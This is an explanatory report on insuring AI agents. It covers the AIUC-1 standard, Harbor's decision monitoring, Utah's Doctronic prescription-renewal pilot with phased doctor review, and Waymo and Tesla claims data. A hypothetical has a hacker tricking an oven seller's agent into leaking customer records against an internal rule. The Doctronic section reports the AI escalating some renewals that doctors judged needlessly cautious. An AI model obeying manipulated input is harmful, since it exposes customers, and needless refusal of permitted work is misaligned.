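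Two other requirements give people a role without having them approve each output. C009 calls for ways to collect users' feedback in real time and for people to intervene when something goes wrong, which resembles monitoring with power to intervene. E004 calls for a named person to be accountable for each system change that needs formal approval, and for a record of the approval. Under E004, the oven seller's head of operations might approve a switch to a new AI model, and the agent could then send 100,000 quotes without her seeing any of them.

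By contrast, AIUC-1 requires independent testing of how the agent uses its tools. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an outside expert has to check at least every three months whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions beyond its role. Aguardic, which sells compliance software, says all four of the standard's reliability requirements are mandatory. They cover preventing hallucinations and unsafe tool use, and having outsiders test for both.

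Under AIUC-1, human review of individual outputs is therefore less essential than limits on the system and tests of those limits. That could change quickly, because AIUC updates the standard every quarter. An underwriter could also ask a particular customer for more than the certificate requires.

The Cloud Security Alliance explains this emphasis by arguing that traditional human-in-the-loop governance "simply doesn't apply in the same way" when an agent completes a complex piece of work by itself. That is true of a task with hundreds of small steps, but many agents take a few important actions, such as sending a payment, and a person could approve those without slowing down the rest.

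In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC proposed that financial institutions write a formal conclusion for each high-risk deployment. The conclusion would record the tests, the remaining risks, the conditions of approval, the accountable decision-maker and the changes that would require a new assessment. This resembles human sign-off, except that the decision-maker approves the system rather than its output.

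AIUC both writes the standard and sells the insurance. It says other insurers back its policies, so those insurers probably bear most of the losses, while AIUC gains from signing up more customers. AIUC therefore probably has less reason to keep the tests hard than it would if it had to pay the claims for unreliable agents it certified. The arrangement works best if the insurers check the standard for themselves.

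### Software that checks every decision

A quarterly test can be out of date the next day if the firm changes the model or gives the agent a new tool. Harbor, a San Francisco company that launched in October 2026 with $10 million from investors, is trying to solve this problem by monitoring agents continuously. Its co-founder Jesús Santos said that assessing an agent's risk at a single point in time "seems useless" at the current pace of development.

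Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) describes Harbor's service, which finds every AI agent a company runs and measures each agent's operational, security and regulatory risks. The service then checks every decision against the company's own rules, blocks any that break them, and reassesses an agent whenever its model, tools or data change. Harbor says it insures the remaining risk.

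A rule against quoting less than 90 per cent of the list price would have blocked the oven seller's $1,900 quote before the customer saw it. The software would apply that rule the same way to every quote, which no clerk with nine seconds per item could do. But a price rule would not detect a false claim that a rival's ovens catch fire. A rule requiring every manual to state a gap behind the oven would accept 2 centimetres as well as 20, because software cannot check for a correct answer until somebody knows what one looks like.

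Harbor's insurance is much less clear than its monitoring. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) says the company wants to put "its own money behind whatever risk is left". If that money is only the $10 million Harbor raised, one large claim could use up all of it, including what Harbor needs to run the business. Harbor's launch announcement didn't give a policy limit or name an insurer behind the cover, so customers should ask for both.

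### Human review as one control among several

Dawson, of Armilla, explains why these insurers don't insist on human review. He told AFP that the whole intent of advanced AI is "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". An insurer that required a person to approve every decision would be asking customers to give up much of what they bought the AI for. Trout and colleagues define AI agents as systems that act with limited or no human oversight, so any insurance for such agents has to allow some unreviewed work.

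Dawson was describing why companies buy AI, not what Armilla's policies require. Armilla also assesses whether a customer's risk management meets international standards, which usually include some form of human oversight. A firm with no one responsible for its AI might therefore struggle to get cover, even if Armilla would accept an agent that sends most of its emails without anyone reading them first.

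Armilla avoids covering anything related to medical diagnostics, as well as AI applications focused on mental health, according to The Star. It has not publicly offered to cover these uses on the condition that a doctor approves each output. Other insurers may take a different view, and Doctronic, an AI medical service, has obtained malpractice cover elsewhere.

The public evidence therefore suggests that specialist insurers treat human review as one control among several. They seem to value it more for decisions about the system, such as whether to deploy it or change its model, than for individual outputs. That is sensible for price quotes, where software can enforce a limit and the firm can often correct a mistake. It is harder to defend for wiring advice, where one wrong answer could start a fire. Testing the system every three months is a poor substitute for having an electrician review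 the advice, and a careful underwriter might still ask for that review.

### Mixed losses and unpublished wordings

Buying a separate AI policy can lead to disputes over which insurer should pay when a loss has more than one cause. Suppose a hacker tricks the oven seller's agent into sending out customer records, and the agent ignores an internal rule that should have stopped it. The cyber insurer could argue that the $500,000 loss came from an AI malfunction, while the AI insurer could argue that it came from a cyberattack.

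Zhu argues that policies should state in advance how insurers will divide such losses. If the two policies allocated 60 per cent to the attack and 40 per cent to the AI's failure, the cyber insurer would owe $300,000 and the AI insurer $200,000. A $25,000 deductible on each policy would reduce the seller's total payout to $450,000. The seller could also negotiate for the insurers to split the bill equally at first and settle their shares later. Without an agreement, it might have to pay for the response itself while the insurers dispute who owes what.

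Records of human approval could affect how the insurers split the loss. If a clerk approved the message that contained the customer records, either insurer might blame the clerk rather than the hacker or the AI. A buyer should ask for wording that covers an AI error even if an employee fails to catch it.

Policies are difficult to compare on points like this because most full wordings are unpublished. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, ordinary policies and exclusions, and had to rely largely on insurers' public statements. If an insurer stated on a product page that a policy covered hallucinations, they counted them as covered, although the contract might contain exceptions. They warn that their results are an upper limit on coverage, and that they would have counted substantially fewer risks as covered if they had required evidence from the actual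 wording.

Specialist insurers have also published very little about the claims they have received, refused or paid, so outsiders cannot check whether agents with an AIUC-1 certificate cause fewer losses than agents without one, or whether Armilla's tests predict which models will fail. The insurers may not know yet either, because most of these products are less than two years old and a lawsuit over an AI mistake can take longer than that to settle.

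## Has AI been insured to act without a human's approval?

Specialist policies already cover AI agents that answer customers without anyone approving each reply. Medicine is a harder case, because a prescription normally needs a licensed professional's approval. Doctronic, a health technology company, says it has malpractice insurance for an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah. The state has agreed to let the system eventually work without a doctor approving each renewal. But as of about August 2026, the latest date with public information, doctors were still approving all of them, so there is no public evidence of how the policy would treat a decision that no doctor reviewed.

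### How the AI renews a prescription

A patient proves their identity online and photographs their pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against records from Surescripts, a network that tracks prescriptions, then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, recent illness and other medicines. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, but the roughly 190 drugs it can renew include antidepressants and blood thinners.

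These rules come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, this is the final contract, signed by the state and Doctronic in October 2025. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements for the pilot, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

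### What is known about the insurance

Doctronic announced the policy in January 2026. The company said that the policy covers the AI itself and ensures that it is held to the same legal standards as a doctor (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). The claim about legal standards goes too far, because courts decide what Doctronic owes an injured patient and the policy only helps it pay. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

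Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, arranged the policy through the Lloyd's market before launch. Many insurers do business at Lloyd's, and the name of the one that would pay a claim is undisclosed, as are the policy's limit, premium and exclusions. The most important undisclosed detail is whether the cover or the price changes when doctors stop approving each prescription renewal.

Utah does not seem to have required malpractice insurance. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources and to repay the state for any liability that arises from the pilot, but not to carry a malpractice policy. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), does not mention insurance.

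Doctronic still had good reason to buy a policy that names the AI. In *Mind the AI 'stack gap', Tego CEO warns*, Eric Lowenstein of Tego, which underwrites medical indemnity insurance, describes how every insurer could refuse a claim after an AI error in a hospital. The malpractice insurer could say that the AI, not a clinician, made the decision. The cyber insurer could say that nobody broke into the network, and the software supplier's E&O policy may exclude bodily injury.

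Doctors could also face claims over renewals they never saw. The agreement allows a doctor to be the "named prescriber" on a renewal without any contact with the patient. The state promises not to discipline a doctor for playing only that role, but a patient could still sue. Doctronic has not disclosed whether its policy would pay for the doctor's defence.

### A malpractice policy and a $200 cap

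Suppose a patient on apixaban, a blood thinner, has started taking ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The AI renews the apixaban without asking about over-the-counter painkillers, and the patient has a bleed that costs $400,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

When the pilot began, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also capped damages at $200 or six months of the patient's fees, whichever was greater. A liability policy normally pays only what the policyholder owes, so if a court had enforced the cap, the patient might have received $200 even under a policy with a $10 million limit. The insurer's main cost would then have been Doctronic's legal fees.

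A court might have refused to enforce the terms, but the patient would have had to sue to find out. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals. It argued that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the state's Medical Licensing Board, lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. For roughly the first four months of the pilot, Doctronic advertised malpractice insurance while its own terms denied that it could be liable for malpractice.

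### Where the three phases come from

Doctronic designed the phases itself. They appear in its proposal to the state, and that proposal binds the company because it became part of the agreement. No public document gives the insurer any role in the phases, although the insurer may have set its own conditions.

In the first phase, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards, so the patient may already be taking the drug. In the third, doctors review a monthly sample. The state and the company have described the numbers differently:

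| Source | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month |
| Founders, in Nolan | First 250 renewals in each medication category | Not described | 10 per cent random sample |

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also attributes the rule of 250 per drug class to Doctronic. The agreement's drug list has at least nine broad groups, so if Doctronic counts by those groups, doctors would approve at least 2,250 renewals, rather than 250, before the whole list moved past this stage. Counting by class is also safer, because the first 250 patients overall might mostly want blood pressure pills, and their renewals would provide very little evidence of how the AI handles apixaban.

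Doctronic has to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no threshold for moving between phases. In April 2026, the state said only that "consistent safety" had to be shown first.

### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small, but neither article gives the number of cases.

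For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out as follows:

- The AI recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor agreed with about 655 (91 per cent) and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 65.
- A second doctor looked at those 65 and judged that about 43 could go ahead as they were. That raised the agreement rate to 97 per cent and left about 22 renewals that neither doctor accepted.
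- The AI escalated 280 requests. Doctors thought it was right to escalate about 193 and overly cautious with the other 87.

The 97 per cent figure favours the AI, because second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first doctor disagreed with it. They would probably have questioned some of the 655 agreed renewals if they had reviewed those too. The state's slides give a fairer comparison, which is that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

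Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, and they relied on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor reviewing the apixaban renewal would see no mention of ibuprofen and would probably approve it. Agreement rates are therefore a poor way to detect questions the AI should have asked but didn't. The state has since started an independent review.

Doctronic has also advertised a much higher figure, saying that its AI matches doctors 99.2 per cent of the time. That figure measures agreement on treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care appointments. In the same study, the AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases. Telecare Aware's *AI doctor Doctronic raises 40M Series B but faces controversy* quotes a JAMA Health Forum article, which points out that part-owners of the company wrote the study and that it tested Doctronic's general chatbot rather than the renewal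 system.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Using a published risk scale, Doctronic rated none of its disagreements with doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. These results are encouraging, but an insurer could learn little from them about unreviewed renewals, because a doctor had a chance to stop every bad renewal in those months.

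### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing without one could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

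The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and that the state could change or cancel it if it missed safety benchmarks. Their main reason was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

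The board objected to an AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor, and the state defended the pilot by pointing to doctors' reviews, which it plans to phase out. That defense was good in April, but it will be weaker in the second phase, when doctors review renewals only after the pharmacy receives them, and untrue in the third, when they review only a sample.

The May memo addressed some of the medical concerns more directly. It proposed taking flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, off the list. For apixaban and similar drugs, it proposed that the AI ask about bleeding and recently started painkillers such as ibuprofen before every renewal. Patients on these drugs would also see a doctor after about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. The memo does not limit these checks to a particular phase, so doctors would keep a regular role for the riskier drugs even if nobody approved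 individual renewals. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

### Where the pilot stands

Fierce Healthcare reported about seven months into the pilot that it was still in its first phase, and no later source confirms this. Doctronic's founders had said in January that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. If the agreement's limit of 250 patients still applied, far fewer had used it. Doctronic may instead have been counting 250 renewals per drug class, or the state may have wanted more evidence before moving past the first phase.

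*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's AI medical pilots on 9 October, along with Legion, Nolla and August. The agreement's 12 months ended later that month. The state could extend it once, for up to another year. There is no public record of an extension or of a move to the second phase, so it is unclear whether Doctronic's AI was still renewing prescriptions in December 2026.

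### Human review as probation

Most of the review conditions that insurers might write would last as long as the policy. In Utah, by contrast, humans supervise the AI closely at first and less as its record improves.

Legion Health's pilot is the clearest example because it has pass marks. Its AI renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or controlled drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors review the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. Their agreement with the AI must exceed 98 per cent in the first stage and 99 per cent in the second. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91 and 97 per cent would both fall short if Utah measured them in the same way.

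Serious mistakes could still occur after a probation in which doctors found no dangerous renewals. If they found none among the first 250, the true rate would very probably be below about 1 in 83. If they found none among 1,250, it would very probably be below about 1 in 417. The true rate might be far lower, but 1,250 cases are too few to show that. At 1 in 417, 20,000 renewals would include about 48 dangerous ones. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argued to Nolan that small error rates can cause real harm at scale.

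Sampling in the third phase would add evidence slowly. If the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month and five are dangerous, a 5 per cent sample has about a 23 per cent chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10 per cent sample has about a 41 per cent chance.

The AI may also change after it passes. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it overly cautious. That would help patients waiting for medicine, but the earlier results would come from a more cautious system than the one in use. The agreement does not restart the count after such a change. It also has no rule for returning to full review if the samples reveal mistakes, although the state can end the pilot at any time.

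In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". TechTarget reports that he wants common standards for deciding when an AI is ready to practise medicine, as there are for doctors. Utah's slides suggest a similar idea, a "digital residency" in which the state would monitor an AI after its initial training, much as hospitals supervise junior doctors.

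An insurer could adopt the same model without waiting for the state. Its policy could require a doctor to approve each renewal until the AI had passed a set number of reviews, and after that to review only a sample. To fix the weaknesses in Utah's version, the insurer could require doctors who don't work for the company, have them question some patients directly, and restart the count for a drug class whenever the company changed how the AI handles it. Doctronic's insurer may already require some of this, but the policy's terms are not public.

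## Do self-driving cars have fewer claims, and do they pay lower premiums?

The evidence on cars is much better than the evidence on prescriptions. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has run cars for hundreds of millions of miles with nobody in the driver's seat and has had far fewer liability claims per mile than human drivers. It is much less clear whether this has made its insurance cheaper. The clearest discount for automated driving goes to Tesla owners, who still have to watch the road. Neither case shows whether a machine with a person checking it has fewer claims than the same machine on its own, which is what an insurer of office AI most needs to know.

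### Liability claims against Waymo

Liability claims are more informative to an insurer than a count of crashes, because claims depend on who was responsible. If a van rear-ends a stationary robotaxi, the claim normally goes to the van's insurer.

Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, compared claims against Waymo with claims against private motorists in the same postal areas. Waymo provided its own claims. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, provided the human benchmark, built from more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of driving.

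Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had about three property-damage claims, or 0.78 per million miles. Human drivers would have had about twelve over the same distance, or 3.26 per million miles. Waymo had no injury claims, while human drivers would have had about four. Luck could have contributed, but human drivers would have less than a 2 per cent chance of going that far without an injury claim.

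In 2024, Swiss Re and Waymo extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. At the rates for human drivers, it would have had about 75 and 25, so its claims were 88 and 92 per cent lower, respectively.

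Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars have automatic braking and other aids that prevent some crashes whoever is driving. Compared only with recent models, Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims, so newer equipment explains little of the gap. The injury figure is less certain because it is based on only two claims, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 99 per cent.

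Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the first study relied on a possibly inaccurate estimate of how far the human drivers travelled. If people drove further than estimated, their true claim frequency was lower. But they would have had to drive about four times as far as estimated to erase the gap in property-damage claims.

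Waymo's involvement is a better reason for caution, because the company helped write both studies and supplied the claims and mileage data for its own cars. Swiss Re's involvement is somewhat reassuring, because an insurer that underestimates claims loses money, but Swiss Re may also want Waymo's business.

### Crash reports

Researchers outside Waymo have found a similar pattern in crash reports. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. They had to deal with uneven reporting, because federal rules made self-driving companies report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often don't report real crashes.

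The researchers therefore read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 incidents met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas.

This method depends on judgement, but to reverse the result, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 of the 372 reported incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars. Those reports covered incidents of any size. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance.

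| Measure, per million miles | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-damage claims, first study | 0.78 | 3.26 | Di Lillo and colleagues |
| Injury claims, first study | 0 | 1.11 | Di Lillo and colleagues |
| Property-damage claims, second study | 0.36 | About 3.0 | Calculated from Jang |
| Injury claims, second study | 0.08 | About 1.0 | Calculated from Jang |
| Crashes worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues |
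| Injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | Teoh and colleagues |

Waymo's advantage varied a lot between cities. Its crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on only two crashes. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because the human drivers' record includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city.

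Claims fell by more than crashes did, probably because Waymo's cars cause fewer of the crashes they are in. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the car in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into them only 40 per cent less often.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same imbalance across all the companies that file federal reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit automated cars from behind about eight times as often as automated cars hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Automated cars also had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a vehicle was turning across oncoming traffic.

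Those results show which kinds of crash happen, not how often. Cruise and most other operators have published little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and the finding that self-driving cars have fewer claims covers only Waymo.

Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. A 2025 study by its researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found that the biggest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Waymo had reached 271 million driverless miles and calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. The company also puts its reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

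The figure of 841 depends heavily on the benchmark for human drivers. It implies that Waymo avoided about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, but human drivers in the IIHS study had only 1.49 per million miles, so Waymo must be using a human rate more than twice as high. Its earlier studies reasonably added an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the unreported share of injury crashes at about a third, and adding those would raise 1.49 only to about 2.2. Different streets, years or definitions presumably account for the rest of the gap.

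### Easy roads, empty cars and rare disasters

Waymo chooses where its cars drive. Its driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the researchers also excluded freeways from the data on human drivers. They could not correct for every difference, however, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow roads tend to cost less, whoever is driving.

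In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo also had nobody inside who could be hurt. In Jang's comparison of crash types, empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone. This benefits the insurer but isn't evidence that the automated vehicles drive better.

Waymo has staff who can assist its cars remotely, although nobody approves each turn or lane change. In the terms used for office AI, this is autonomous operation with people on call. A firm that runs an AI agent without such staff cannot assume that the agent will match Waymo's record.

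The evidence is weakest on the most expensive crashes. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without one. Severe crashes have also ended the programmes at Uber and Cruise. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

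The first Swiss Re study also covered 35 million miles of Waymo testing in which a trained specialist sat behind the wheel and monitored the automation. Claims were again significantly lower than for human drivers. Comparing these miles with the driverless miles would not isolate the specialist's effect, because the test cars probably ran on earlier software and on less familiar roads.

Of the 89 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered worth reporting to the police, 25 happened during supervised use. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so outsiders also can't tell from crash reports whether the supervised cars crashed more or less often per mile than the driverless ones.

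### How an insurer weighs a short record

American insurers have been slow to base prices on these results. Their trade body NAMIC wants credible data on how often automated cars have losses, what causes them, and how much the losses and repairs cost before insurers price automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

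"Credible" has a technical meaning in insurance. A small fleet with no claims may be safe or may have been lucky, so an insurer blends the fleet's own record with a wider benchmark. This is called credibility weighting:

Estimated claim frequency = (Z × the fleet's own frequency) + ((1 − Z) × the benchmark)

Z is a weight between 0 and 1. In the standard method, it equals the fleet's miles divided by the sum of its miles and a constant, K. K is large when a single fleet's results vary a lot from year to year, because a short record is then weak evidence, and small when fleets differ a lot from each other, because other fleets are then a poor benchmark.

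Suppose a new robotaxi company has driven 10 million miles and had four liability claims, or 0.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same city have 4 per million. The insurer sets K at 30 million miles, so Z is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. Its estimate is then:

(0.25 × 0.4) + (0.75 × 4) = 3.1 claims per million miles

If the average claim costs $20,000, the expected loss is 6.2 cents a mile, compared with 8 cents for human drivers. A fleet with 90 per cent fewer claims is therefore priced as if it had only about 23 per cent fewer. If it keeps the same record until it has driven 90 million miles, Z rises to 0.75 and the expected loss falls to 2.6 cents a mile.

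That first price is too cautious. At the human rate the fleet would have had 40 claims, and it had four, which is too large a difference to be luck. The mistake is using human drivers as the benchmark for a driverless fleet whose record already differs so much from theirs. If the insurer used other driverless fleets, with an average of 0.8 claims per million miles, the same calculation would give 0.7 claims and an expected loss of 1.4 cents. But few driverless fleets have a long public record, so the insurer might have little data except Waymo's.

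Jang applies the method to Waymo's federal crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, using the four-city average of 5.59 reported crashes per million miles as the benchmark. Phoenix had a rate of 2.90 over 47 million miles, which gives its own record a weight of 0.455 and produces an estimate of 4.37. Austin's rate was 10.15, but over only 7 million miles, so its record gets a weight of 0.115 and its estimate is about 6.1. These weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of its estimate.

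Those rates can't be read as insurance prices, because federal reports include minor crashes and crashes that were someone else's fault. Reported crashes are roughly ten times as common as liability claims against Waymo.

A fleet that moves to a new city has no local record. Jang proposes using data from other cities, with the most weight on those most similar in road layout, pedestrian numbers and past crashes. Boston's estimate would rely mainly on data from San Francisco, and Denver's on data from Austin and Phoenix. These estimates are extremely uncertain. For Boston, the top of the likely range is about 58 times the bottom. A first million miles without a crash would cut the central estimate by about half, while three crashes in that distance would nearly double it.

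In tests, a model that borrowed data from similar cities did not predict Waymo's crashes better than a simpler model that treated cities as interchangeable. Jang's simulations suggest that about twelve cities would be needed to show a benefit reliably. For now, an insurer entering a new city would probably have to add a large margin for uncertainty, however good the fleet's record is elsewhere.

Software changes make the problem harder because each new release of Waymo's software could be better or worse than the last, while a human driver's risk changes little from year to year. About 99 per cent of the crash records in Jang's data carry the same broad version label, so they provide very little evidence of how an update affects risk. Shared software also means that a fault could affect nearly the whole fleet at once, which is the same accumulation risk that worries insurers of office AI.

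### Half price for Tesla's automated miles

By January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade was charging Tesla owners in Arizona 50 per cent less for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. With the owner's permission, Lemonade uses Tesla's data service to count automated and manual miles separately, so the owner doesn't have to install a device or report mileage.

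Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year, 6,000 of them with Full Self-Driving on, and a manual mile costs 8 cents to insure. If the whole premium depends on mileage, the driver pays:

(4,000 × $0.08) + (6,000 × $0.04) = $560

Without the discount the premium would be $800, so the driver saves 30 per cent.

Lemonade planned to start offering its Tesla FSD insurance in Oregon on 26 February. The insurance reached Colorado by June (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*), and Lemonade (2026) announced its expansion to Missouri in September. In October, Lemonade extended it to older Teslas with a previous generation of computer, for drivers in states including Arizona and Colorado.

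Full Self-Driving requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over, so Lemonade's discount reflects the difference between a person supervising a machine and a person driving alone, not the absence of a human. If anything, Lemonade is rewarding a form of human oversight. The driver's role is like that of the employee who watches the oven seller's agent send quotes and can switch it off, but a driver can often prevent the first mistake because the danger is visible through the windscreen.

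IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising an automated car wears down people's attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Lemonade bases its price on whether the software is on, and its explanation of the policy doesn't mention checking whether the driver is paying attention.

To support the size of its discount, Lemonade cites Tesla's figures rather than its own claims data. Tesla reports 52 per cent fewer crashes overall with Full Self-Driving, 14 per cent fewer on highways and 63 per cent fewer elsewhere. If those figures are right, a flat 50 per cent discount is too large on highways and slightly too small on other roads. The policy could therefore attract drivers who use the software only for highway commuting, because they get half price for miles that are only 14 per cent safer.

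Tesla's figures may also partly reflect when people use the software. A driver who turns it on for a clear road and off in a snowstorm makes the automated miles look safer and the manual miles more dangerous. Lemonade's discount can still make sense, because it only requires that automated miles produce fewer claims, whatever the reason. But the discount could become a problem if it led people to use the software in worse conditions, since a driver who saves 4 cents for every mile with it on has a small reason to leave it on in the snow.

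The best test would be Lemonade's own claim frequency for automated miles, ideally split by type of road. Until Lemonade publishes that, its discount is evidence of what one insurer is willing to charge for those miles, but not of how much it pays in claims on them.

Tesla also has its own insurance business. New York's regulators rejected its car insurance filing because it would have covered only Teslas, according to Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026). Tesla should know more than Lemonade about how its cars are driven, but it also has a reason to underprice, because cheap insurance for automated miles would help it sell cars and software. A low premium from Tesla would be weaker evidence of low risk than the same premium from a company that sells only insurance.

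### What driverless fleets pay

Waymo's premiums would be much better evidence than a supervised Tesla's of how insurers price a car with no human driver, but they are much harder to find because large fleets usually negotiate their insurance privately. Lemonade advertises its Tesla discount to the public.

Insurers price robotaxis by the mile, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). This makes sense when there is no driver whose age and record could set the price. In September 2026, Waymo agreed to develop insurance with Allianz Partners for its planned European service, starting in Germany. The work covers fleet insurance, general and product liability, and new kinds of policy for autonomous vehicles, as well as claims handling, safety research and vehicle recovery, according to Browning's *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of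 European robotaxi rollout* (2026).

Waymo's premium is hard to compare with a motorist's because the two may need different policies. A private driver needs car insurance but not product liability insurance. A robotaxi company may need both, because an injured person could blame either the software or the way the company ran the car. The company's car insurance could get cheaper while its product liability insurance got more expensive.

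Costs may also fall by less than the number of claims. If a fleet has 90 per cent fewer liability claims but each one costs three times as much, perhaps because juries award more against a large company than against a motorist, its expected loss falls by 70 per cent. The Swiss Re studies also did not measure damage to the robotaxi itself. Teoh and colleagues note that these cars carry expensive sensors in exposed places, where even a minor impact can damage them. If a fleet had 68 per cent fewer crashes but each repair cost three times as much, it would save almost nothing on repairs.

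A large company may also choose to pay most claims itself. Suppose a fleet covers the first $1 million of every claim and buys insurance only above that. A 90 per cent reduction in ordinary claims would save the fleet money but hardly affect the insurer, which pays only for catastrophic crashes. Waymo's record provides the least evidence about those crashes, so the premium could stay high even if the cars are much safer than human drivers.

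None of this suggests that removing the driver makes a fleet more expensive to insure. Waymo's claims record is good enough that its liability cover should eventually cost less per mile than a human driver's, provided severe crashes also turn out to be rare. But the public evidence for this comes from claims data rather than actual premiums.

### Why office work is harder to measure

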